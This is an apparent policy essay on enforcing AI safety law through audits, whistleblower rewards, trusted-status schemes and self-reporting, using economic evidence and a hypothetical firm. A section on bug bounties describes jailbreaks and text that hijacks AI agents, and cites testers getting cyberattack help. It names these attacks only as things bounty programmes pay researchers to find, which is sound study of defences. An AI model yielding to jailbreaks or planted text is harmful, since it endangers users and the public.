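Brundage and colleagues begin their case for audits with the pressure on a company's own staff. A company that wants to launch a product also employs the people who judge whether it is safe, and managers can press them to narrow their tests or approve it early. Outside auditors have less reason to care about the launch date and may notice dangers that a close-knit team has persuaded itself to dismiss. Auditors who work with several companies can also compare them and spread good methods.

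There is some direct evidence that outside testers can find defects in time for developers to act on them. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. But these developers took part voluntarily, and the cases include no comparison with similar models that had no outside testing. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

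The most common objection is that developers usually choose and pay their auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that this could repeat what happened with bond ratings before 2008, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators with full editorial control, and to give several groups the same access that their own safety staff have.

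AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have reason to want an accurate assessment because it would risk its own money if it overlooked a defect. Brundage and colleagues also think payment by insurers deserves attention, but they expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They don't recommend any payment model yet because they find little evidence about which ones work.

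Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit is hard to apply to an auditor that specialises in frontier AI, because it has only a few possible clients. If a law demands more audits than this workforce can do well, auditors may rush them and do poor work. A firm could then pass an audit that had barely raised the chance of detection.

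### The Gujarat experiments

A field experiment on industrial pollution in India tested what happens when firms no longer choose and pay their auditors. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year, who measures the factory's pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. The regulator certified auditors, limited them to three consecutive years at the same factory, and could decertify them for false reports. Even so, a factory could buy a report for as little as $200, although collecting and analysing the samples properly at a typical textile factory would have cost about $800.

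Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. The other half kept the old system as a control group. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat fee of about $900.
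- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of the control factories and found that the old system worked badly. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings there as compliant, but about 56% of the engineers' readings were within the legal limits. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. For one air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

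The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations at the reformed factories. The improvement therefore can't be explained just by better auditors joining the scheme. Reported pollution also jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this part had an effect of its own, although the researchers didn't introduce it at random. The experiment can't separate the effects of the other parts. (Accuracy pay isn't an auditor bounty, because it rewards a correct reading whether or not the factory is breaking the law.)

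The reformed factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control factories, mainly because of reductions in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The deterrence condition helps explain this pattern. When reports became more truthful, every violator was more likely to be caught, but the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the sample. The worst polluters therefore had a strong reason to clean up, while a factory slightly over the limit could expect little punishment for staying there.

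The reform led factories to pollute less, but auditors reported more violations at factories under the reform than at control factories. Counting reported violations would therefore have misrepresented the reform's effect on pollution.

The same researchers tested a simpler idea at the same time. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong factories. When inspectors chose for themselves, half the factories had fewer than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might have ten. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An earlier version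 of the study (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the average inspection in the random scheme cost factories about half as much as a normal one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

Neither the audit reform nor the extra inspections did much to raise the share of factories that obeyed the law, but the audit reform did reduce pollution at the worst factories, where the regulator was ready to act on what it learned. Random checks seem to have been more useful for keeping auditors honest than for finding polluters. An auditor who faces a 20% chance of a back-check has a reason to report every factory accurately, while a random inspection of a fairly clean factory achieves little.

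### From hundreds of factories to a few AI firms

The lesson about auditors' incentives probably carries over to AI. Gujarat's old system had certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification, but still produced false reports. California's auditor registry and the Illinois ban on shared financial interests are similar safeguards, and both still let the developer choose its auditor. The proposal that California consider assigning auditors itself is closer to what worked in Gujarat.

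Random assignment would be less effective in AI, though, because there are only a few qualified auditors, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Each AI auditor would meet the same developers repeatedly and might hope for research work or jobs from them. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, but they accept that long ones may be impractical with so few experts.

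Back-checks would need some adaptation for AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet and compare the results with a numerical limit. A second AI auditor could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests, provided the developer had kept an unchanged copy of the model. That would show whether the first auditor had run and reported the tests honestly, but it wouldn't settle whether the results made the model unsafe to release under a standard as loose as the FRONTIER Act's.

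The problem with random inspections may matter less for AI, because a regulator with only a few firms to watch could examine all of them every year. It would still have to choose which of each firm's many models and internal systems to examine, and the Indian results support choosing those that seem most dangerous.

The biggest difference between the Gujarat factories and AI firms is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, and the factories had seen it cut off their neighbours' electricity. An honest report about an AI firm would have much less effect if the worst consequence were a $1 million fine. As far as the experiment shows, the factories also weren't racing each other for a large prize, so a penalty that changed their behaviour might not be enough for two AI firms due to launch within weeks of each other.

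### How an audit could speed up a release

Audits could also lead firms to release sooner, most obviously by reassuring customers. Brundage and colleagues present this reassurance as a benefit. They expect audited developers to win business from governments and cautious companies, get better insurance terms, and have evidence to show in court if something goes wrong. They give reasons for expecting these effects but don't measure them.

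Whether a certificate would encourage rushing depends on how well the auditor can tell sound models from defective ones. Suppose a certificate is worth $20 million in extra sales and the auditor refuses it only after finding a defect. A firm caught with a defective model then loses the certificate and pays the $100 million sanction, so it will repair first once the chance of detection passes 25%, compared with 30% without a certificate. But if the auditor passes nearly everything, a careless firm gets the same $20 million as a careful one, six weeks earlier. Legal protection for audited firms could also encourage rushing. If a court halved the sanction because the firm had passed an audit, a 40% chance of detection would mean an expected sanction of only $20 million, and the firm would rush.

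Firms might also hurry to release a model before an audit rule takes effect. They would have a strong reason to if the rule required an audit before each new release and exempted models already on the market. Illinois's yearly audits should create less of a rush, because they examine how the company follows its safety plan, and launching a model earlier doesn't exempt the company. The prediction that firms would rush is based on their incentives, not on a documented AI release.

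Finally, preparing for audits may take time away from safety work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that thorough audits take up company staff time as well as the auditors', but they don't estimate how much. Matt O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that when the law requires an assessment, assessors can find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. His experience is relevant but doesn't measure how much safety work is lost.

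Losing even a little of the engineers' time to an audit could change the firm's decision. If the invented firm's safety engineers spent a quarter of their time preparing for the audit, the six-week repair would take eight weeks, and waiting would cost $40 million instead of $30 million. A 40% chance of detection would then no longer give the firm a financial reason to repair first.

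## How paying for reports changes what firms and employees do

About thirty of the invented firm's employees already know about the defect that an auditor would have to find. Suppose the rival brings its launch forward, so that the six-week repair would now cost the firm $50 million. An audit with a 40% chance of finding the defect makes the expected sanction $40 million, and the firm rushes. Now add a reporting bounty that creates a 30% chance of at least one employee telling the regulator, whatever the auditor finds. The defect escapes only if both fail, so the detection probability is

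1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%.

The expected sanction rises to $58 million, so the firm does better to repair first. Neither the audit nor the bounty alone would have been enough to make repairing first the better choice.

The firm can face this 30% risk even if every employee is very reluctant to report. If thirty people decide independently, each needs only a 1.2% chance of reporting. The 58% chance of detection is more fragile, because it assumes that auditors and employees miss defects for unrelated reasons. Poor record-keeping at a firm may cause both to miss the same defects. If the correlation between their misses is above about 0.36, the chance of detection drops below 50% and the firm rushes again.

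A reporting bounty would pay employees, who can know about a defect before release, to tell a regulator. Today's AI bounties instead mostly pay outside researchers to test products already on sale and report defects to the company that made them. The best evidence on paying employees comes from American programmes that reward people for reporting fraud.

### What reporting costs an employee

When a tip leads to sanctions above $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The agency's investigators check the tip, and the reward comes out of what the firm pays. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government, lets an employee sue on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Department of Justice investigates in secret after the employee sues, then decides whether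 to join the case.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, examined more than 5,000 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. By the employees' account, firms ignored most of the problems they raised, tried to cover up 10% and opened an internal investigation into only 6%. Firms fired the employee in more than a third of cases and did not retaliate at all in just 21%. In the long run, whistleblowers earned about $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues from the same firm, though this figure is rough because the researchers inferred incomes from people's neighbourhoods. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, or more than twenty years of the lost income.

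An employee of an AI company may have much more to lose. Suppose one of the invented firm's engineers would lose $2 million by reporting, about what Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. A 10% share of the $100 million sanction is $10 million, so reporting would pay if it had more than a 20% chance of success. But a 30% share of SB 53's $1 million maximum fine is only $300,000, and the engineer would get nothing under the SEC's rule, which requires a sanction of more than $1 million.

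When a bounty is a share of the fine, a small fine gives employees little reason to report. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend sanctions large enough to outweigh what a firm gains by breaking the law. If sanctions are too small to make rewards attractive, Beri and Baker would give AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC does. They would still keep the reward below the sanction, because otherwise an employee and a firm could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

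### Whether money brings in more reports

Dey and colleagues tested this using three appeals-court decisions that increased what whistleblowers could earn under the False Claims Act. Each decision applied only in some court districts, and the decisions came at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in those districts with what happened elsewhere. The number of lawsuits rose by 6.9%. The Department of Justice also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%.

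The 6.9% measures the effect of raising rewards in a programme that already paid well, so it can't show how many reports an industry's first bounty would bring in.

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) directly tested the effect of introducing a reward in a laboratory experiment with 471 participants. Each firm had a manager and two employees. The manager could break the law to increase the firm's earnings, which benefited the employees too, at the expense of six participants who played the public. If an employee reported the manager, the employee lost $2.50 and the manager lost $7. In half of the treatments, the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether the public knew about the harm and whether its members could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

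| What the public knew and could do | Employees willing to report, no reward | With reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, could not respond | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of the harm, could respond | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of the harm, could not respond | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of the harm, could respond | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four settings and had no effect in the fourth. Butler and colleagues could only speculate about why, and the two groups compared in that setting had fewer than 25 employees each. The lack of effect would matter for AI if it held up, because a confidential programme also shields whistleblowers from public praise and blame. But the participants were students deciding over a few dollars, with no career or equity at stake.

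Rewards have also reduced reporting outside the laboratory. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing*, asked 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report colleagues who had been absent. When the ministry might punish the absentees, 15% of employees reported someone without payment, but 10% did when offered money. When Fiorin guaranteed that the reports would stay with the researchers, payment raised reporting from 6% to 12%. The employees seem to have disliked taking money for harming a colleague.

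A bounty could be less effective among AI researchers in San Francisco than in a large, anonymous corporation, because the researchers form a small community and an engineer's report of a defect might lead to the colleagues who approved the release losing their jobs. Reporting may still feel easier for the engineer than for a teacher in a small community, since the engineer's report harms a company and the teacher's harms a fellow teacher.

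Beri and Baker studied whistleblowers' motives in 30 real cases to prepare for a possible AI whistleblower office, which would receive and investigate tips and reward the people who sent them. At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly on moral grounds, and 27% partly for money. Money might have been the sole motive for only one of them, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. But only four of the 30 used a channel that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that money matters little. Beri and Baker also cite research on people who reported drug companies under the False Claims Act. These whistleblowers could expect a share of the proceeds, yet named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons.

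The 30 cases were drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so all of them involve people who spoke up and succeeded. A bounty has to persuade people who would otherwise stay silent, and the best clue about what stops them is what the 30 had to overcome. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. A large reward might not persuade many more people to report if the office offering it never seems to act.

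### Whether firms then break fewer rules

More reports help the regime mainly if firms expect them and behave better as a result. The strongest evidence that this can happen comes from Berger and Lee (2022), *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* The SEC's whistleblower programme, created by the Dodd-Frank Act, applied to every US public company from 2011, so there was no obvious control group. But 17 states and the District of Columbia already had laws that could reward people for exposing fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested, so the new programme changed less for those companies than for the rest.

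Berger and Lee compared the two groups and found that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% among the newly exposed companies. They didn't find that it changed what companies paid their auditors. In a separate test, exposure to the state laws reduced the likelihood of fraud by 11.5%, and the effect was larger where whistleblowers stood to earn more.

Berger and Lee measured fraud with the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is that someone has manipulated them. The score doesn't depend on anyone catching the fraud, so it avoids the main problem with counting detected defects. But a company could also improve its score by learning to make false accounts look ordinary, so a better score doesn't entirely rule out concealment. Berger and Lee suggest a more hopeful mechanism: worried managers tighten their internal controls to find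 and correct fraud before an employee reports it. They didn't estimate what the programme cost.

In the laboratory experiment, managers seemed to break the law less often when employees could earn a reward, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law at all.

A 12% to 22% fall in rushed AI releases would be worth having, but the estimate for fraud may not carry over to AI. AI companies don't publish anything like audited accounts that an outsider could use to score the risk of a defect. Fraud also tends to last long enough for someone to report it. In Beri and Baker's sample, 80% of the wrongdoing was ongoing, and where they knew the end date it had typically lasted about three years. The invented firm's rival will launch within weeks, which leaves much less time for anyone to report a rushed release.

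### Would bounties attract false reports?

Critics worry that rewards will lead employees to invent or exaggerate violations. In an earlier version of their work, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) noted that only 30% of False Claims Act cases ended in a settlement, which could mean that many had no merit. But the settled share went up when rewards rose, and it should have fallen if larger rewards mainly attracted bad cases. In Afghanistan, payment didn't make the reports less accurate either.

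Beri and Baker reply that the harm comes from false reports that succeed, which weaken deterrence just as auditors do when they wrongly fail sound models. In the running example, if false reports led the regulator to sanction 8% of firms that had repaired their models, a repair would lower the expected sanction from $58 million to $8 million. That $50 million saving is no more than the cost of the repair, so the firm would have no financial reason to repair its model.

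Rejecting unsuccessful reports takes time. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. An AI office would have fewer companies to watch, but it would need people who can evaluate frontier models to check its tips, and auditors already compete to hire them.

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, a theoretical paper, supports rewards if they are balanced with penalties for fraudulent reports and the courts' standard of proof. Where retaliation is severe, both the rewards and the penalties need to be larger. This balance is harder to achieve in AI than in accounting because the proposed standards are so loose that an engineer who reports the 12 failures in good faith could look like someone chasing a reward. Tough penalties might then silence honest employees as well as dishonest ones. The fraud studies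 don't show how often that would happen in AI.

### Would employees wait for a bigger reward?

A bounty set as a share of the sanction can reward people for waiting. If the offence is releasing a defective model, there is no offence until the release, so an engineer who reports the 12 failures in time to stop the launch earns nothing. An engineer who waits until the day after the launch could earn $10 million. Lawmakers could avoid this by making it an offence to skip a required test or hide its results, or by paying a fixed sum for reports made before release.

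Even after a release, an employee may still earn more by waiting to report, because the sanction, and with it the award, can grow with the harm. Scheetz and Wall found that office workers and managers who knew about the Dodd-Frank programme seemed more inclined to delay a report. In follow-up interviews, people appeared confused about whether the size of the fraud or of the sanction determined the award. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, but it is a reason to take the risk of delay seriously.

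The usual reply is that employees compete with each other, since the SEC rewards only original information. Suppose our engineer could collect $10 million now or $20 million later. If there is a 58% chance that the auditor or a colleague will report the defect first, waiting is worth only $8.4 million on average, so the engineer reports now. The same undercutting that leads firms to release earlier could therefore lead employees to report earlier. But if no colleague knows about the defect and there is only a 40% chance that the auditor will find it, waiting is worth $12 million on average, so the engineer waits.

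In Beri and Baker's cases, at least 67% of whistleblowers first raised the problem within a year of discovering it. That is quick for a fraud that lasts years, but far too slow for a launch two weeks away. Investigations are also slow. *Benefits of whistleblower programs outweigh costs* (2014), an article on research into financial fraud cases, reports that cases with whistleblowers take nearly 10 months longer to complete than cases without them. A bounty can still deter a firm that expects to be penalized later, but to stop a launch, the regulator would need the power to delay the release while it checks the report.

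### Would employees stop telling the firm first?

A firm can usually repair a defect faster than a regulator can investigate it, so a bounty could do harm if it led employees to go straight to the government. In an earlier version of Dey and colleagues' paper, whistleblowers had reported internally first in only half of the cases, but that share didn't fall when the appeals courts increased the rewards. Internal reports were also less common at firms with weaker governance, which were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so some employees who bypassed the firm may have had good reason to.

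These figures probably make firms look less responsive than they are. When a firm fixes a problem an employee raises, there is usually no lawsuit, so the case never enters the data. For the same reason, the research can't show whether rewards led firms to resolve more complaints quietly, or whether fewer employees raised small problems with their managers. An AI bounty could protect internal reporting by paying employees who told the firm first and went to the regulator only if the firm didn't act. The firm would have only a few days, because a longer wait would let the launch go ahead.

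### Would firms tell fewer employees?

If every employee who knows about a defect might report it, a firm can lower its risk of detection by telling fewer of them. In the running example, if each employee who knows has a 1.2% chance of reporting, telling 15 people instead of 30 is enough to bring the chance of detection just below 50%, and the firm will then release the model unrepaired. If five people know, the bounty raises the chance of detection from 40% to only about 43%.

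Secrecy can hurt a firm, because engineers can't repair a weakness they don't know about, and teams that can't see each other's results may waste time or create new defects. This harms firms that intend to make repairs much more than firms that have already decided to release the model as it is.

An auditor could check who has access to test results, and a law could give safety staff a right to see them. Berger and Lee's method would not show whether companies responded to the SEC's programme by restricting information. Butler and colleagues' experiment couldn't either, because it asked employees what they would do once they knew about the violation. How a bounty affects who learns about a defect inside an AI company therefore remains an open question, and whether the second step of the running example works at all could depend on the answer.

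### Paying outside researchers

An outside researcher usually learns about a defect by attacking a product already on sale. The researcher does this work unpaid and could face legal action from the company, although OpenAI promised legal protection in its 2024 bounty rules for model safety research that followed its policy. The company then checks the report and decides whether to pay a reward.

OpenAI has paid for reports of ordinary security flaws since April 2023. It initially excluded safety problems in its models because, according to Bizz Buzz (2023), it considered them "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." In March 2026 it began paying for reports of some safety problems. Its rules cover attacks in which planted text hijacks an AI agent, harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions (OpenAI,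 2026). They exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Researchers can earn up to $7,500, but the company decides the amount, according to SecurityWeek.

OpenAI runs a separate private programme that does pay for jailbreaks, if a single prompt can defeat a set of biological safeguards. In July it made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes similar offers from Anthropic and Google.

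| Programme | What earns a reward | Maximum | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents; leaks of proprietary information; account evasion | $7,500 | No jailbreaks; a hijack must work at least 50% of the time |
| OpenAI, private biology bounty | One prompt that defeats the biological safeguards | $50,000 | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
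| Anthropic, private jailbreak bounty | New jailbreaks that draw out detailed biological information | $35,000 | Application or invitation, and non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI systems; leaks of users' data; theft of a model | $20,000 | No jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content |

The invented firm's weakness would earn nothing under rules like those of OpenAI's public programme, because the testers were trying to get help with a cyberattack. That makes their 12 successes jailbreaks, which such rules exclude. Even if the weakness had been a way to hijack an agent, an attack that worked 2.4% of the time would fall far short of the 50% requirement. The critique's objection to this requirement is that a determined attacker may need only one success. The requirement protects the company from flukes, which are common in systems that can answer the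 same question differently each time, but it also excludes rare failures that could do great harm.

The public safety programme has paid out little. DIGIT reported two rewards averaging $500 within days of the programme's launch. By then, OpenAI's security programme had rewarded 417 reports. The critique later counted six safety rewards, with recent ones averaging $250, the minimum. (It dates the programme's start to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so its count may cover a longer period.) OpenAI's products may have few such flaws, which the critique gives as the most likely explanation. But few people may be looking, or the company may be rejecting reports it should pay for. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it has accepted and rejected, so outsiders can't tell why it has paid so few rewards.

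The reward is also small compared with what the company offers for security bugs. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports a top reward more than 13 times as high. Outside researchers can also earn more by delaying a report. Someone who found a qualifying biological jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in June 2026 and held it until the July announcement could have earned $50,000 instead of $25,000, but another researcher might have claimed the reward first, or OpenAI might have fixed the weakness. There is no sign that anyone did this.

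These programmes can help a company that wants to find and repair its defects. They do much less to deter a company that doesn't want to, because it receives the report itself and doesn't have to tell a regulator. A non-disclosure agreement may also prevent the researcher from telling anyone else. A company could even use a bounty as a reason to test less before release, since $50,000 for an outsider's discovery is far less than the $50 million that six weeks of repairs would cost the invented firm.

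A bounty that sent outsiders' reports to the regulator would work more like the one for employees. If it gave researchers an independent 20% chance of finding the defect, the total chance of detection would rise from 58% to 66%, and the firm would repair it even if waiting cost $65 million. But most researchers can't start looking until the model is on sale. To prevent a rushed release, they would need access before the launch, and the company currently decides who gets it.

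## Trusted status and protection for firms that report themselves

Audits and bounties raise the chance that a regulator learns of a defect, but if the fine is small, the invented firm still does better by rushing. The regulator may be unable to raise the fine. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) quotes economist Winston Harrington's remark that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair", and adds that a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If the firm has trusted status, the regulator can also penalize it by withdrawing that status.

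### Harrington's two groups of firms

In 1988 Harrington tried to explain why many American firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a trusted group and a targeted group. It inspects trusted firms with probability *p*₁ and fines violators *F*₁. For targeted firms, the probability *p*₂ and the fine *F*₂ are both higher. A trusted firm that fails an inspection moves to the targeted group. A targeted firm that passes one returns to the trusted group with probability *u*. All other firms stay in their current group.

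If complying costs *c* per period, a targeted firm complies when

*c* < *p*₂*F*₂ + *δp*₂*uV*.

Here *V* is how much less the firm expects to pay in future if it is trusted than if it is targeted, and *δ* is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. The first term on the right is the expected fine, and the second is what the firm gains from the chance of regaining trusted status.

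*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model with numbers that show how this works. Trusted firms face a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while targeted firms face a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The next period counts 0.9 times as much as the current one. Complying costs 200, which is more than a targeted firm's expected fine of 150. But if passing an inspection brings a 90% chance of returning to trusted status, that status is worth about 277, and the prospect of regaining it adds about 112 to the 150. The total of about 262 is more than 200, so the firm complies. If the chance of return is only 10%, trusted status is worth more, 500, but the firm is so unlikely to regain it that the prospect adds only about 23. The total is then about 173, so the firm breaks the rules.

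The same firm cheats whenever it is trusted. Its expected fine is then only 10, and demotion would at worst make it comply at a cost of 200 per period. It won't pay that cost now just to avoid a chance of paying it later. In the long run, the firm is trusted, and therefore cheating, about 69% of the time. The prospect of trusted status makes targeted firms comply, but only because they can cheat for a while once they have it.

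A regulator that knew the firm's costs could do better by making trusted status harder to regain. With a 23% chance of returning to trusted status, the firm would still comply while targeted, but would spend only about 37% of its time trusted and cheating. At 22%, it would stop complying. That precision is unrealistic, and Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs.

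Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students choose repeatedly between complying and violating. The table shows the share of the targeted group's choices that were violations.

| Cost of complying | 10% chance of return | 90% chance of return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 18% |
| 200 | 49% | 37% |
| 375 | 81% | 64% |

The model predicts that, at a cost of 200, the better chance of return would cut violations from 100% to zero, but it cut them only from 49% to 37%. The students responded to the incentives imperfectly and made more mistakes when those mistakes cost them little. So a regulator shouldn't expect much from a rule that makes compliance only slightly more profitable than cheating. In the trusted group, at the same cost and with the better chance of return, 89% of choices were violations, close to the model's prediction.

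Field data also partly fit the model. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's finding that regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for three to six months after discovering a violation. But *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation for why firms comply when fines are low, which is that regulators overlook some violations to win more compliance elsewhere.

### What an AI firm would lose with its good standing

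Demotion would hurt an AI firm more than a firm in Harrington's model, because extra audits take time even if the firm follows every rule. Suppose the six-week repair costs the invented firm $30 million, the law caps the fine at $20 million, and the chance of detection is 40%. The expected fine is $8 million, less than the cost of the repair, so the firm rushes the release.

Now suppose the firm has trusted status, which means one audit a year instead of four. Each audit delays a launch by three weeks and costs the firm $15 million. If the regulator catches the firm rushing, it withdraws the status for two years. The six extra audits cost $90 million, so the firm loses $110 million in total if it is caught. Its expected loss is now $44 million, and it does better to repair first.

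However, fewer audits also make detection less likely. The firm repairs only if the chance of detection is above about 27%. If cutting audits from four to one lowers that chance from 40% to 25%, the expected loss is $27.5 million and the firm rushes. The regulator could avoid this by making audits quicker for trusted firms without making them less frequent or thorough.

A firm that loses trusted status also needs a way to regain it. Cason and Gangadharan describe a version of the model, by Greenberg, with a third group for habitual offenders that no firm can leave. The threat of being put in this group can greatly reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes condemn innocent firms, every firm eventually ends up there, and the distinction between good and bad records disappears. Auditors would cause the same problem if they condemned some sound AI models.

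### When a trusted firm inspects itself

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how oversight can fail when a regulator hands much of the inspection to a firm it trusts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to competition. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing modified its existing 737 because designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more. A modified 737 would also spare airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots.

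The new version had larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed.

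In Harrington's model, a firm loses its trusted status when an inspector sees a violation. If the firm's own staff do much of the inspecting, it may keep that status despite a serious defect. Boeing's reputation also rested on decades of earlier 737s, from which the FAA could learn little about the new software. Similarly, an AI firm's record of safe chatbots is poor evidence that a new model will be safe when it can operate other software without supervision, so it would make sense to suspend trusted status when a firm's next model differs greatly from its last.

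Barkett and colleagues chose this case because investigators had documented it thoroughly, and they accept that it can't show how often such arrangements fail. They doubt that the people involved weighed penalties against profits. In their account, organisations under pressure gradually accept practices that would once have alarmed them, because nothing has gone wrong yet. If this happens at AI firms, the threat of losing trusted status may not deter them, because nobody there will think the firm is breaking a rule.

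### The price of admitting a defect

The more a good record is worth, the more a firm loses by admitting a defect. Suppose the invented firm released its model in good faith and finds a defect a month later. Admitting it would cost the full $110 million. Staying silent carries a 40% chance of losing the same amount, an expected loss of $44 million, so admitting the defect costs $66 million more than hiding it. Without trusted status, the firm would risk only the $20 million fine, and the difference would be $12 million. In general, if a hidden defect is discovered with probability *p* and discovery costs the firm *L*, admitting the defect costs (1 − *p*)*L* more than hiding it.

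Protected self-reporting closes this gap by making admission cheaper. In the scheme set out by Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a firm that counts only money prefers to report when the reduced penalty *r* satisfies

*r* ≤ *pL*.

For the invented firm, the reduced penalty can be at most $44 million. If the regulator sets it at that amount, a firm deciding whether to rush expects to lose as much as before, so deterrence doesn't weaken. The regulator saves the cost of investigating firms that come forward, and a firm that dislikes risk benefits from trading an uncertain loss for a certain one.

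Self-reporting has further benefits in later models. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) describes work by Innes, who found that more harm gets repaired when reporting comes with a duty to repair, because firms that stay silent make repairs only if caught. Firms that report also have less reason to spend money on avoiding detection.

The discount has to apply to the loss of trusted status as well as to the fine. If the regulator waived the $20 million fine but still withdrew trusted status, reporting would cost the firm $90 million and it would stay silent.

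If the discount is too generous, a firm can profit by releasing a defective model and then reporting it. If a firm that reports pays only $10 million and keeps its status, it could release a model it knows to be defective, save the $30 million that waiting would have cost, report the defect the next day and come out $20 million ahead. The reduced penalty must be more than $30 million to prevent this, but at most $44 million to attract reports. If the chance of detection were only 25%, silence would cost $27.5 million on average, and no penalty could do both. Protected self-reporting therefore depends on audits and bounties to raise the expected cost of staying silent.

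A regulator could offer the discount only for accidental defects, which would let it be more generous to honest firms. But the regulator would need to know what the firm knew at release. A firm planning to claim an accident has a reason to leave no test results behind, a form of strategic ignorance.

### Self-reporting under US environmental law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered this kind of discount since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation can avoid punitive penalties. Stafford lists nine conditions, including that the company must find the violation through its own checks, report it within 21 days and before an inspector announces a visit, and normally correct it within 60 days. The policy excludes repeat violations and any that caused serious harm.

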